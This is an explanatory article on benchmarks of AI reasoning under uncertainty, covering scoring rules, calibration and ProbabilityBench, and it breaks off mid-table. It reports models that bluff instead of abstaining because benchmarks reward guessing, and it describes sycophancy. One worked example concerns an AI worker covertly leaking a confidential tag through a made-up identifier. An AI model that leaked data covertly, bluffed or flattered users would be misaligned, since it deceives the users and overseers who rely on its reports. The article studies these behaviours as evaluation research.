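# Benchmarks of AI reasoning under uncertainty, and what they tell overseers about changes in capability

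## What reasoning under uncertainty is, and why testing it matters

Reasoning under uncertainty means drawing conclusions and making choices when the available information does not settle the matter. A doctor does this when reading an ambiguous scan, and a government does it when deciding how much vaccine to order. It involves estimating how likely something is, revising that estimate when evidence arrives, and deciding what to do. A person can do one of these well and another badly. For example, a mayor may correctly estimate a 30% chance of flooding but still make a poor decision about whether to close the river road.

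People now ask AI systems such questions, and researchers have built benchmarks to measure how well the systems answer. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so researchers can compare different systems or successive versions of one system. Some benchmarks test the parts of the work separately. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, prompts each model once for its probability and again for its decisions under nine different rules for penalizing mistakes. Most tests, however, concern the first part, the stated probability.

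### Probability as a degree of belief

When a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, one long-standing reading treats the number as a degree of belief, meaning how confident the forecaster is. The number can't be how often it rains over many repeats of tomorrow, because tomorrow happens only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes the classic way to define degrees of belief, which uses bets. Suppose a bet pays one pound if it rains and nothing if it does not. A person's degree of belief in rain is the price, in pounds, at which they would as readily buy the bet as sell it, so a price of 70 pence means a degree of belief of 0.7.

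Betting prices also show why degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone gives each of two election candidates a 30% chance of winning, but only a 40% chance that one or the other wins. An opponent can buy a bet from this person that pays £1 if either candidate wins, for 40 pence, and sell them a £1 bet on each candidate for 30 pence apiece. The payouts cancel whoever wins, and the opponent keeps 20 pence. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and a set of probabilities coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

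Coherence is a weak requirement, because a person's probabilities can be perfectly coherent and have nothing to do with the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to add further requirements. One comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who considered someone who habitually judges yellow toadstools unwholesome. He held that this person's best degree of belief that a given yellow toadstool is unwholesome is, in general, the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are. This is the idea behind calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

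Philosophers developed this account for people. The tests don't depend on whether an AI system believes anything in a fuller sense, because they use only the number the system reports. People sometimes have reason to misreport their opinions when they bet, and an AI system's stated number may also be a poor guide to what the system would act on.

### Revising a probability with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule prescribes how a probability should change when evidence arrives. The probability before the evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, explain the rule with breast cancer screening and illustrative figures in whole numbers:

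- Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer and 990 do not.
- Of the 10 women with cancer, 9 test positive.
- Of the 990 women without cancer, 89 also test positive.

A woman who tests positive is therefore one of 98, and 9 of those 98 have cancer. The positive test raises her probability of having cancer from a prior of 1% to a posterior of about 9%. Many people expect a far higher figure because the test catches nine cancers in ten. They overlook the large number of healthy women, some of whom also test positive.

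The prior matters as much as the test, because the same positive result can justify very different conclusions in different groups. If the same test were given to a group in which 100 women in 1,000 had cancer, 90 of those 100 would test positive, along with 81 of the 900 healthy women. A woman who tested positive would then have about a 53% chance of having cancer.

Trained people find this hard. Feufel and colleagues gave two puzzles of this type to 577 final-year medical students. About a third solved the one stated in percentages, and 68% solved the one stated in counts. An hour of training raised those figures to 64% and 89%. The puzzles had different subjects (poisonous mushrooms and a town choir), so the wording may not explain the whole gap, but an earlier meta-analysis of 35 articles also found that counts help. The human standard for judging AI systems on such problems is therefore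 not especially high.

### Ignorance and chance

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge and aleatoric when it comes from the inherent randomness of an event. Uncertainty about the top card of a shuffled deck is epistemic, because it disappears once someone looks at the card. Uncertainty about when a radioactive atom will decay seems to be aleatoric. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) gives these definitions as the usual ones but cautions that the terms have no precise meaning.

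The distinction affects what a good answer looks like. No amount of study can improve on a one-in-six probability for each number on the next roll of a fair die. But a good response to a question about an obscure official's birthday might be to look it up or admit ignorance.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what information one counts as available. A coin toss is chance to a spectator, but perhaps not to a laboratory that can measure the coin's speed and spin. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that neither kind is absolute, since a change of context can turn one into the other. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026), for example, generates each simulated case from a set of underlying factors and uses a fixed rule to turn them into the outcome. Someone who saw every factor would have no uncertainty about the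 outcome. The model under test sees only some of them, and the uncertainty that remains is irreducible for anyone with only that information.

Many researchers go further and define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes this. Suppose a bathroom scale reads two kilograms too heavy. Its owner's uncertainty about his weight is a lack of knowledge, yet a thousand more weighings on the same scale will not reduce it, while a single weighing on a different scale would. The paper therefore distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more data of the same sort would reduce from epistemic uncertainty that only data from another source would reduce. This matters in practice because training an AI system on more of the same material may not make it well calibrated.

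### Language models and the programs around them

Most of the systems tested are language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a sequence of words. They learn to do this in a first stage, called pretraining. In a second stage, called post-training, developers adjust the model so that it follows instructions and gives helpful answers, often by rewarding the responses that human raters prefer.

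*A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that a fluent, confident answer can still be wrong because the model produces plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. Researchers call a confident, plausible falsehood a hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically, in a simplified setting, why pretraining alone tends to produce such errors even when the training text contains none. A model can learn grammar from its patterns and country capitals from repetition, but a birthday follows no pattern and may appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

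AI models usually run with other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term scaffolding for the tools that developers give a model, such as memory and a web browser, and the code that connects them. A scaffold may also let a model attempt a question several times and combine the results. The difference between a model and its scaffold matters for testing because a scaffold can improve a system's answers without any change to the model.

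### Why marks of right and wrong are not enough

An ordinary exam gives one mark for a correct answer and none for anything else. Two candidates might both choose the second of four options, one with good grounds for thinking it is 60% likely to be correct and the other at random. If it is correct, both get the mark.

Adding more questions helps only partly. Over a hundred questions of this kind, the random guesser would score about 25 and the other candidate about 60. A third candidate, who knows 60 of the answers for certain, has no idea about the other 40 and happens to get all of those wrong, would also score 60. The two candidates who score 60 are very different to anyone who has to act on their answers, because the third could have said in advance which answers to rely on, and the exam doesn't record that information.

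Exams of this type also reward bluffing. A guess might earn marks and a blank earns none, so a candidate who wants the highest mark should never admit ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten widely used AI benchmarks. Nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they may end up favoring versions that bluff.

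Results on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, show this effect. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong, while the company's GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. Yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, so a reader who saw only the accuracy figures would choose the less trustworthy model.

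The obvious remedy is to ask for a probability, but researchers cannot tell from one outcome how likely an event was. Dai and colleagues start from this difficulty. If it rains after a forecast of 60%, the evidence available the day before might have justified 60%, 30% or 95%. Researchers therefore need either a great many questions or some other way to learn the right probability.

### Three kinds of reference

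Every test compares the stated probability with something, and the existing tests use three different kinds of reference.

In some tests the probability is **known by construction**, because the researchers invent the world that the questions describe. One of the short memos that Dai and colleagues wrote concerns an AI worker that files an error report under a 16-letter identifier it made up. The question is whether the worker used the identifier to smuggle out a confidential tag. The researchers specified how often each hidden circumstance occurs, so they can calculate the exact answer, 0.765, and compare a model's answer with it without luck affecting the result. They can also calculate the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any predictor could reach with the information given. The best guess on this memo is "yes", which will be wrong 23.5% of the time. The drawback is that the problems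 are artificial. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* treats its own invented problems as a litmus test, because a model that fails on fully specified problems deserves caution on messier ones. Success is weaker evidence, since real problems are rarely fully specified.

Some tests ask about a fact that is already settled, so all the uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance. But a model may have seen the answer in its training text, in which case the test measures memory. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by using 178 statistics calculated from large datasets on pay, company finance and health. Many are so specific that probably nobody has published them, such as the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a given range. The model has to give a spread of possible values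 with probabilities attached, so the researchers can check its confidence as well as its best estimate.

Training text cannot contain the outcome of an event that has not happened yet. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes ForecastBench, a test that gives AI systems 500 new questions every two weeks. One question was whether the Philippines would see more riots in a particular 30-day period than its average over the previous year. People outside the laboratory ask questions like these. However, the answers are slow to arrive, and each is only a yes or a no. The organisers found that they needed about 50 days of predictions to estimate a model's performance reliably.

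### Why overseers watch these results

Overseers are the AI developers and public bodies that watch for large-scale harm. They are particularly interested in societal-scale risks and capability shifts. A societal-scale risk is a risk of harm to a whole society or to many countries. (EU law uses the related term "systemic risk".) A capability shift is a change in what an AI system can do that is large enough to alter a judgment about risk. The size of a change in a test score does not determine whether a shift has occurred. A ten-point gain on a benchmark might not alter any judgment about risk, and a new scaffold might produce a shift even though the model is unchanged.

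Good judgment under uncertainty is a capability that can add to risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent partly by its ability to carry out tasks that involve "multiple steps and uncertain outcomes along the way", with little or no human oversight. Such an agent has to judge which step is likely to work, when to check a result and when to abandon a plan. An agent that judges these things better should fail less often, whether its task is booking travel or breaking into a computer network. This argument rests only on what the tasks require, so it does not show how much harm a given improvement would add.

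Bastani and colleagues claim more broadly that forecasting is a valuable proxy for general intelligence because it draws on gathering data, reasoning about causes, thinking in probabilities and synthesizing information. If so, a rise in forecasting scores could signal wider progress. But the rise would be hard to interpret, since an improvement in any one of those skills might have produced it.

Societies may come to rely on AI judgments about risk. Renda and colleagues argue that language models must be able to turn background knowledge into well-calibrated estimates before they are used in high-stakes work such as policy analysis, and the models they tested in 2025 fell well short of this. Improvement is welcome for such work, although the same improvement might be a warning sign in an agent acting on its own.

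Post-training adds the further hazard of sycophancy. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes this as a systematic tendency of models to agree with their users, which is most dangerous when the user wants criticism. An official who asks a model to check a reassuring estimate may just be told that it is right. A health ministry that asks how likely a severe pandemic is within ten years may also have to wait all ten years for an outcome, and one outcome is little evidence of whether the stated probability was sound. Until then, the ministry has to judge the answer largely by the model's record on other questions.

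## How a stated probability is scored

To judge a forecaster by its record, statisticians use a scoring rule, which turns each stated probability and the actual outcome into a number. The choice of rule matters because under a poor one, a forecaster can improve its score by stating a probability other than the one it believes.

### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed one of the oldest and most common rules in 1950. If q is the probability a forecaster gives to an event, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, then

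Brier score = (q − y)²

Testers square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. They average these squares over all the questions, and a lower average is better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Saying 50% always scores 0.25, so an average above 0.25 is worse than answering 50% to every question. Some publications add the squares for both possibilities (that the event happens and that it does not), which doubles every score.

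The rule's main virtue is that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7 on each of many days. A forecaster who reports 0.7 scores 0.09 on the rainy days and 0.49 on the dry ones, for an average of

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

A forecaster who exaggerates and reports 0.9 does better on the rainy days but much worse on the dry ones:

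0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

The exaggeration adds 0.04, the square of the 0.2 error in the stated probability, to the expected Brier score. In general, if p is the true chance and q is the stated probability, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster has no control over the first term, and the second is smallest when q equals p.

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) calls a rule proper if reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The Brier score is strictly proper. Right-or-wrong marking is proper but not strictly so, because reports of 51% and 99% both count as "yes" and get the same mark. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and y instead of its square, a forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 70% would expect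 a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

### Log loss and KL divergence

The other common rule, log loss, uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log loss = −ln q if the event happens, and −ln(1 − q) if it does not

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Log loss is also strictly proper. When the true chance is 0.7, reporting 0.7 costs 0.611 on average and reporting 0.9 costs 0.765. The difference, 0.154, is the KL divergence between the true probability and the reported one:

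KL divergence = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Under log loss, the avoidable part of the expected penalty is the KL divergence, just as it is the squared error (q − p)² under the Brier score. Both are zero only when the reported probability q equals the true probability p. Dai and colleagues can score models by KL divergence because they know p for their invented cases. They point out that one cannot tell from log loss alone how close a model's probabilities are to the truth. An average log loss of 0.6 could come from a perfect forecaster predicting very uncertain events or from a poor one answering easy questions.

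The two rules differ most in how they treat confident errors. If an event fails to happen, a forecaster who gave it 99% gets a Brier score of 0.98 and one who gave it 99.9% gets 1.00, which is almost the same. Their log losses are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who gave it 100% has an infinite log loss, which makes their average infinite too, however good their other answers are. Many testers therefore cap the probabilities they accept.

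As a result, the rules can rank the same two forecasters differently. Suppose a valve works 98 times in 100, and one engineer always reports 90% while another always reports 99.99%. The cautious engineer's avoidable Brier penalty is 0.0064, about sixteen times the confident engineer's 0.0004. But the cautious engineer does better by KL divergence, with a penalty of 0.051 against 0.086. Both rankings are valid, because the confident engineer's number is closer to the truth but would lead anyone who relied on it to expect one failure in 10,000 uses when the actual rate is 200 in 10,000.

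### Calibration, discrimination and chance

A single average does not reveal why a forecaster scored well or badly. Statisticians therefore split it into parts, and a small invented record shows how. A forecaster gives a chance of rain on each of 100 days and uses only two numbers:

| Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 10% | 60 | 12 | 20% |

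The average Brier score is 0.19. It rained on 40 of the 100 days, so the base rate (the overall frequency of the event) is 40%. The score breaks down as

0.19 = 0.24 − 0.06 + 0.01

The 0.24 is the base rate times its complement, 0.4 × 0.6. A forecaster who said 40% every day would get this score, which measures how uncertain the weather was to anyone who knew only the base rate.

The 0.06 is the forecaster's reward for discrimination, which means telling likely cases from unlikely ones. It is the average squared distance between the observed frequency in each group and the base rate: 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.4)².

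The 0.01 is the penalty for poor calibration, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and how often it rained: 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.7)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.2)². The forecaster could remove this penalty without learning more about the weather, by saying 70% instead of 80% and 20% instead of 10%.

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces this three-part split to Allan Murphy, who published it in 1973, and notes that every proper score has a version of it. Many authors combine the first two terms. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021), for example, splits the Brier score into calibration and "refinement", which here would be 0.01 and 0.18.

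Someone with better information could do better than 0.24, so not all of it is irreducible chance. Even the 0.18 left after perfect recalibration may be partly avoidable. Suppose that the 40 days in the upper row were of two types, 20 with a 90% chance of rain and 20 with a 50% chance, and the forecaster could not tell them apart. The group's refinement score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Of this, 0.17 is chance that nobody could remove with the information available, and 0.04 comes from lumping the two types together. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* calls these irreducible loss and grouping loss, using a four-part split it credits to Kull and Flach. With real weather, nobody knows that there were two types of day, so nobody can calculate the 0.04. This is one reason to build tests in which the right probability is known.

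The split also shows why good calibration is not enough. Someone who said 40% every day would be perfectly calibrated over these 100 days, since it rained on 40% of them, but the forecast would be nearly useless because it wouldn't help anyone choose a day for a wedding. The forecaster in the table is worse calibrated but far more useful, and has a better Brier score (0.19 against 0.24). In one of the worlds invented by Dai and colleagues, a journal accepts 24.1% of submissions. A model that gave every manuscript a 24.1% chance would also be calibrated, but its KL divergence would equal all the information the memos carry about the outcome, because the model would have used none of it.

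Testers often report discrimination separately, as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen rainy day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry day, with ties counting as half. The forecaster in the table has an AUROC of 0.75, and someone who always says 40% has 0.5, which is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a forecaster who said 3% and 2% in place of 80% and 10% would still get 0.75.

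### Measuring calibration error

The most common measure of calibration alone is expected calibration error. Testers sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. For each bin, they calculate the absolute gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin. In the rain example both gaps are ten percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 0.10. A variant, root-mean-square calibration error, squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root of the average.

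Grouping forecasts into bins can hide errors. Suppose a forecaster gives 62% to events that happen 68% of the time, and 68% to an equal number of events that happen 62% of the time. Both groups fall in the bin from 60% to 70%, where the average forecast and the average frequency are both 65%. The measured error is therefore zero, even though the forecaster rated the less likely group as more likely. Narrower bins would expose the mistake but leave fewer events in each bin.

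When a bin holds few events, chance alone can produce a gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events, exactly seven will happen only about a quarter of the time, and the average gap will be about 11 percentage points. With 100 events the average gap is about 4 points, and with 1,000 it is about 1. Because the measure ignores the sign of each gap, a frequency that is too high in one bin cannot cancel one that is too low in another. Small samples therefore increase the measured error, and a model tested on 200 questions will tend to look worse calibrated than the same model tested on 5,000.

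*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* avoids fixed bins by using a method called CORP, which assumes only that events with higher forecasts should happen at least as often as events with lower ones. Where the record violates this, CORP pools neighboring forecasts until the order is right. It then replaces each forecast with the observed frequency in its pool, and the resulting improvement in the score is the calibration penalty. In the rain example, no pooling is needed, and the score improves from 0.19 to 0.18, which gives the same penalty as before. CORP removes the arbitrary choice of bins, but its estimates are still uncertain when the sample is small.

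Checking calibration within subgroups makes the sampling problem worse. A model might be calibrated over all loan applicants but too optimistic about one industry and too pessimistic about another. Multicalibration is the stricter requirement that the probabilities match the frequencies within every group in a chosen set. Dai and colleagues measured it using 53 groups in peer review and 45 in credit risk, plus the whole population, and divided each into ten probability bins. The multicalibration error is the largest discrepancy in any bin of any group, after each discrepancy is weighted by the share of all cases that fall in that group and bin.

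Since the researchers knew the true probabilities, they could score those as if a model had produced them. The correct error is exactly zero, but the estimated error was positive in both worlds at every sample size tried. This happens because the measure takes the largest error among several hundred combinations, some of which will be well off by luck. The estimates did shrink toward the correct values as the samples grew. They still separated good forecasts from bad ones, since always reporting the base rate scored far worse than a simple statistical model fitted to 1,000 examples.

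A calibration error is hard to interpret unless testers know what error a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get on the same number of questions. They can estimate this by simulation. They assume the model's stated probabilities are correct, draw random outcomes from them many times, and calculate the calibration error each time. If the model's actual error is no larger than the simulated ones, the test provides no evidence of miscalibration.

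### Calibrated but incoherent

In a workshop paper, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) make a more basic criticism. They argue that researchers rely too heavily on calibration when they judge the confidence of language models. They repeat the point about constant forecasts and add that calibration depends on the choice of questions, so a model that is calibrated on a whole benchmark may be badly miscalibrated on one topic within it. Their formal example is less persuasive because it considers only the questions that a model got wrong, and on those any forecaster that gave its answers some chance of being right will look overconfident.

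Matta and colleagues object mainly that calibration does not test whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, answering "Where was the author of *Dracula* born?" takes one more step than answering "Where was Bram Stoker born?", so a model should not be more confident in its answer to the first question than to the second. They tested this on two-step questions, mainly with one open model from the Qwen family. They had the model answer each question 16 times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. The model was more confident on the two-step version for 31% of the questions.

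That figure probably overstates the incoherence. A share based on 16 attempts can easily be off by ten percentage points, so some reversals would occur by chance even in a coherent model. The paper also acknowledges that the variation in a model's answers may not reflect its beliefs.

A forecast that contains no information can also score well on a coherence test. When the researchers asked the model how confident it was, it reported near-certainty about almost everything, including answers that contradicted each other. The probabilities of rival answers to one question should add up to 1, but on average their sum was off by about 5. These reports still did fairly well on the two-step test, with violations on only 4.9% of questions, because a model that is always nearly certain has little room to be more confident on the harder version.

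Matta and colleagues conclude that calibration and coherence are unrelated, but their evidence is mixed. Asking one small model to reason step by step reduced its calibration error by 22%. The rules of probability require the model's confidence in a two-step answer to equal the product of its confidences in the two steps, and step-by-step reasoning also reduced the gap between these by 41%. But it hardly changed how much the model's confidence varied when the same question was reworded.

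The case for reporting more than one number is stronger. The paper compares Meta's Llama-3.1-70B with a version that had further training on human preferences. The further training improved the calibration error from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, so the model's confidence no longer distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The comparison used only 200 questions per task, but an overseer who saw the calibration error alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

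Proper scores are less vulnerable to these criticisms. They penalize a constant forecast for its lack of discrimination, and they penalize contradictions as long as testers score all the rival answers. If a model gives 90% to each of three incompatible answers and one is correct, its squared errors add up to 1.63. If it had given each a third, the total would have been 0.67. But most tests score only the answer the model settled on, so the contradiction goes unnoticed.

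### Scores relative to another forecaster

A Brier score of 0.09 sounds better than one of 0.19. But if only 10% of the events on a test happen, anyone can score 0.09 by always saying 10%. Raw scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, so testers often measure a forecaster against a reference who answered the same questions. A common form is the skill score:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference's score)

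With the base rate as the reference, the rain forecaster's skill score is 1 − 0.19/0.24, or about 0.21. A score of 0 means the forecaster did no better than the reference, and 1 means the forecasts were perfect. The reference has an unfair advantage here, because nobody knew at the outset that it would rain on exactly 40 days. A base rate from earlier years would be a fairer comparison.

The forecasting website Metaculus compares its users with one another. Its peer score takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, subtracts the average of the other forecasters' logarithms, and multiplies by 100. Suppose one person says 80% and two others say 60% and 50%. The first person earns about 38 points if the event happens and loses about 80 if it does not. The site also averages over the time a question is open, so an early forecast counts for more than a late one.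 When everyone forecasts for the same period, their scores on a question average zero, so the question's difficulty has little effect on the comparison.

Relative scores change when the reference changes, even if the AI system being scored does not. Its peer score will fall if the people it is compared with improve or start copying a better system, and can rise if it enters contests with weaker opponents. ForecastBench, whose entrants do not all answer the same questions, instead adjusts scores statistically for question difficulty.

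### The price of a wrong answer

Many tests ask for an answer and never for a probability. They can still reward honesty about uncertainty if they charge for mistakes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 mark, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L marks. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct can expect

p − (1 − p)L

from answering. Without a penalty this is simply p, so a guess with any chance at all beats a blank. With a penalty, answering pays only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make abstention (declining to answer) worthwhile below a chosen confidence level t, the tester therefore sets L = t/(1 − t):

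| Answer only if more confident than | Marks lost for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

At the 75% level, for example, a model that is 75% sure has an expected gain of 0.75 and an expected loss of 0.25 × 3, or 0.75, so its expected score is zero. Kalai and colleagues give these figures in their 2026 article. Their 2025 preprint mistakenly gave a penalty of 2 for the 75% level, which would make guessing worthwhile from 67%.

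Other versions of the rule create the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues mostly give t marks for abstaining and none for an error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t marks for a correct answer and deducts t for a wrong one, so when t is 0.85, a correct answer gains 0.15 marks and a wrong one loses 0.85. Under this rule, the expected gain from answering is p − t.

This last version is closely related to the Brier score. A model that states 80% is in effect answering at every threshold below 80% and abstaining at every threshold above it. If a tester applies the rule at all thresholds from 0 to 1 and adds up the results, the total is half the mark for correctness (1 or 0) minus half the Brier score. Asking for a probability is thus like testing abstention at every threshold at once, while a test at one threshold shows only whether the model's confidence was above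 or below it.

The penalty can reverse a decision about which system to use. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 on the SimpleQA questions, with and without a safeguard that had the model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have rejected it. With a penalty of 1 for each error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

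Kalai and colleagues also propose printing the marking scheme in the question, so that the model can take the penalty for an error into account. At a penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score without the safeguard from 0.05 to 0.18. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

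More frequent abstention does not prove that a model is applying the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models at the 75% level. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more often, but the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. Some models declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent unless their confidence changed. These models are far smaller than the ones Kalai and colleagues tested, so the result may not carry over. Still, it shows that testers need to vary the threshold and check which questions a model declines before concluding that it applies the threshold.

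## Tests in which the right probability is known

Researchers know the right probability when they invent the situation a question describes. In the simplest tests, the question gives all the probabilities needed and the model only has to calculate the answer. In harder ones, the model has to work out the probabilities from examples.

### Calculating from stated probabilities

*What Are the Odds?* (Paruchuri and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of how models handle statistical distributions. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the test's tasks as estimating the percentile of a value within a distribution. For example, a question might ask what percentage of adults are shorter than a given height. Other tests list observed outcomes and ask which is the most probable.

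Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models*, introduced a test with longer calculations, the Bayesian Linguistic Inference Dataset (BLInD). Each question describes a Bayesian network, which is a set of events with links showing which events affect the probability of which others. One example includes these facts:

- G is true with 40% probability.
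- If G is true, P is true with 22% probability.
- If G is false, P is true with 87% probability.

The question asks for the probability of P. Since P can occur with or without G, the answer is

0.4 × 0.22 + 0.6 × 0.87 = 0.61

A question can also require the reverse probability, that of G given that P is true. By Bayes' rule, this is 0.4 × 0.22 ÷ 0.61, or about 0.14.

BLInD's networks have between two and ten events, and the test set contains 100 questions for each network size. Software calculates the exact answers, and a model's answer counts as correct if it is within one percentage point of the exact one. When Nafar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, it answered 79% of the two-event questions correctly, 27% of the four-event questions and 6% of the ten-event questions.

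GPT-4's mistakes came in the calculation. In separate checks, it extracted every number from the questions correctly and identified every link between events. With three worked examples to follow, GPT-4 got 29% of all the questions right by reasoning in words. The same model got 98% right when it translated each question into ProbLog, a programming language for probability, and a computer ran the program. The models in this experiment date from 2023 and 2024, so the low scores without tools may not apply to newer models.

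BLInD's wording is also very simple. *QUITE* (2024) points out that all of BLInD's sentences come from templates about dummy events. Nafar and colleagues argue that the wording matters less than the number of events and the depth of reasoning, because they found a similar pattern on 100 questions adapted from CLADDER, a more natural-sounding dataset. But CLADDER's sentences come from templates too, so this comparison can't show how models perform on ordinary prose.

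A bank assessing a loan isn't given the probabilities and has to estimate them. Dai and colleagues designed ProbabilityBench to test this kind of judgment, so they give the model case descriptions and past outcomes instead of the probabilities.

### How ProbabilityBench calculates the right answer

Dai and colleagues build each of their invented worlds in four steps:

1. They choose the factors that affect the outcome and decide how likely each combination of factors is.
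2. They write a fixed rule that turns the factors into an outcome.
3. They write a memo that contains only some of the facts.
4. They find every combination of factors that fits the memo and add up the probabilities of those that lead to the outcome.

A small invented case shows how the last step works. A firm has an income of 2 and debts of 4, and it defaults if its income plus its cash buffer is less than its debts. The memo gives the income and the debts but not the buffer, which has three possible values:

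| Hidden cash buffer | Probability | Income plus buffer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3 | Default |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | No default |
| 3 | 0.3 | 5 | No default |

A firm that can exactly cover its debts does not default, so only the smallest buffer leads to default and the right answer is 0.2. If a model reports 0.1, its KL divergence (the avoidable part of its expected log loss) is

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.044

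Log loss is measured in nats when it uses natural logarithms. It penalizes underestimates of a small risk more heavily than overestimates of the same size. If the true probability is 0.2, reporting 0.1 adds 0.044 nats to the expected log loss, while reporting 0.3 adds only 0.026.

Now suppose the memo also states that the buffer is no more than 2. The largest buffer no longer fits, and the two remaining possibilities have a total probability of 0.7. The right answer becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29. In general,

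Right probability = (total probability of the states that fit the memo and lead to the outcome) ÷ (total probability of all states that fit the memo)

The full credit-risk world has eight factors of this kind, as well as the firm's industry and the state of the economy. It also has a small random adjustment that never appears in a memo, so some uncertainty would remain even if the model saw all eight factors. Each memo also includes eight irrelevant details, such as the number of charts in the firm's report, which the model has to learn to ignore.

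The same method gives the answer of 0.765 for the memo about an AI worker that may have smuggled out a confidential tag. The tag is a single letter. A worker that leaks it writes it at a particular position in the 16-letter identifier, and for an error report this is the 13th position. In this memo the 13th letter is *h*, and the auditor knows only that the tag is one of the eight letters from *a* to *h*. If the worker leaked the tag, there was a 1 in 8 chance of an *h* in that position. If it chose the letter at random, the chance was 1 in 26. Leaking and not leaking were equally likely beforehand, so the probability of a leak is

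(1/8) ÷ (1/8 + 1/26) = 0.765

If the 13th letter had been outside the range from *a* to *h*, the probability would have been zero. The memo doesn't mention the 13th position, so a model has to learn the pattern from examples.

The calculation is valid only if the wording of a memo adds no clues and loses no facts. Dai and colleagues ensure this by using one fixed phrase for each fact. They prove that the probability given the text then equals the probability given the facts.

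### Which models did best

Dai and colleagues compared 16 models. Eight were ordinary generative models, and the other eight were "decision models", which return a probability directly. In each world a model saw 25 example memos with their outcomes and then gave probabilities for 300 new cases. The researchers repeated this three times with different cases. Every memo withheld one important fact:

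| World | Question | Withheld fact | Bayes error | Lowest average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Will the journal accept the paper? | Novelty | 9.1% | GPT-5.6 Terra |
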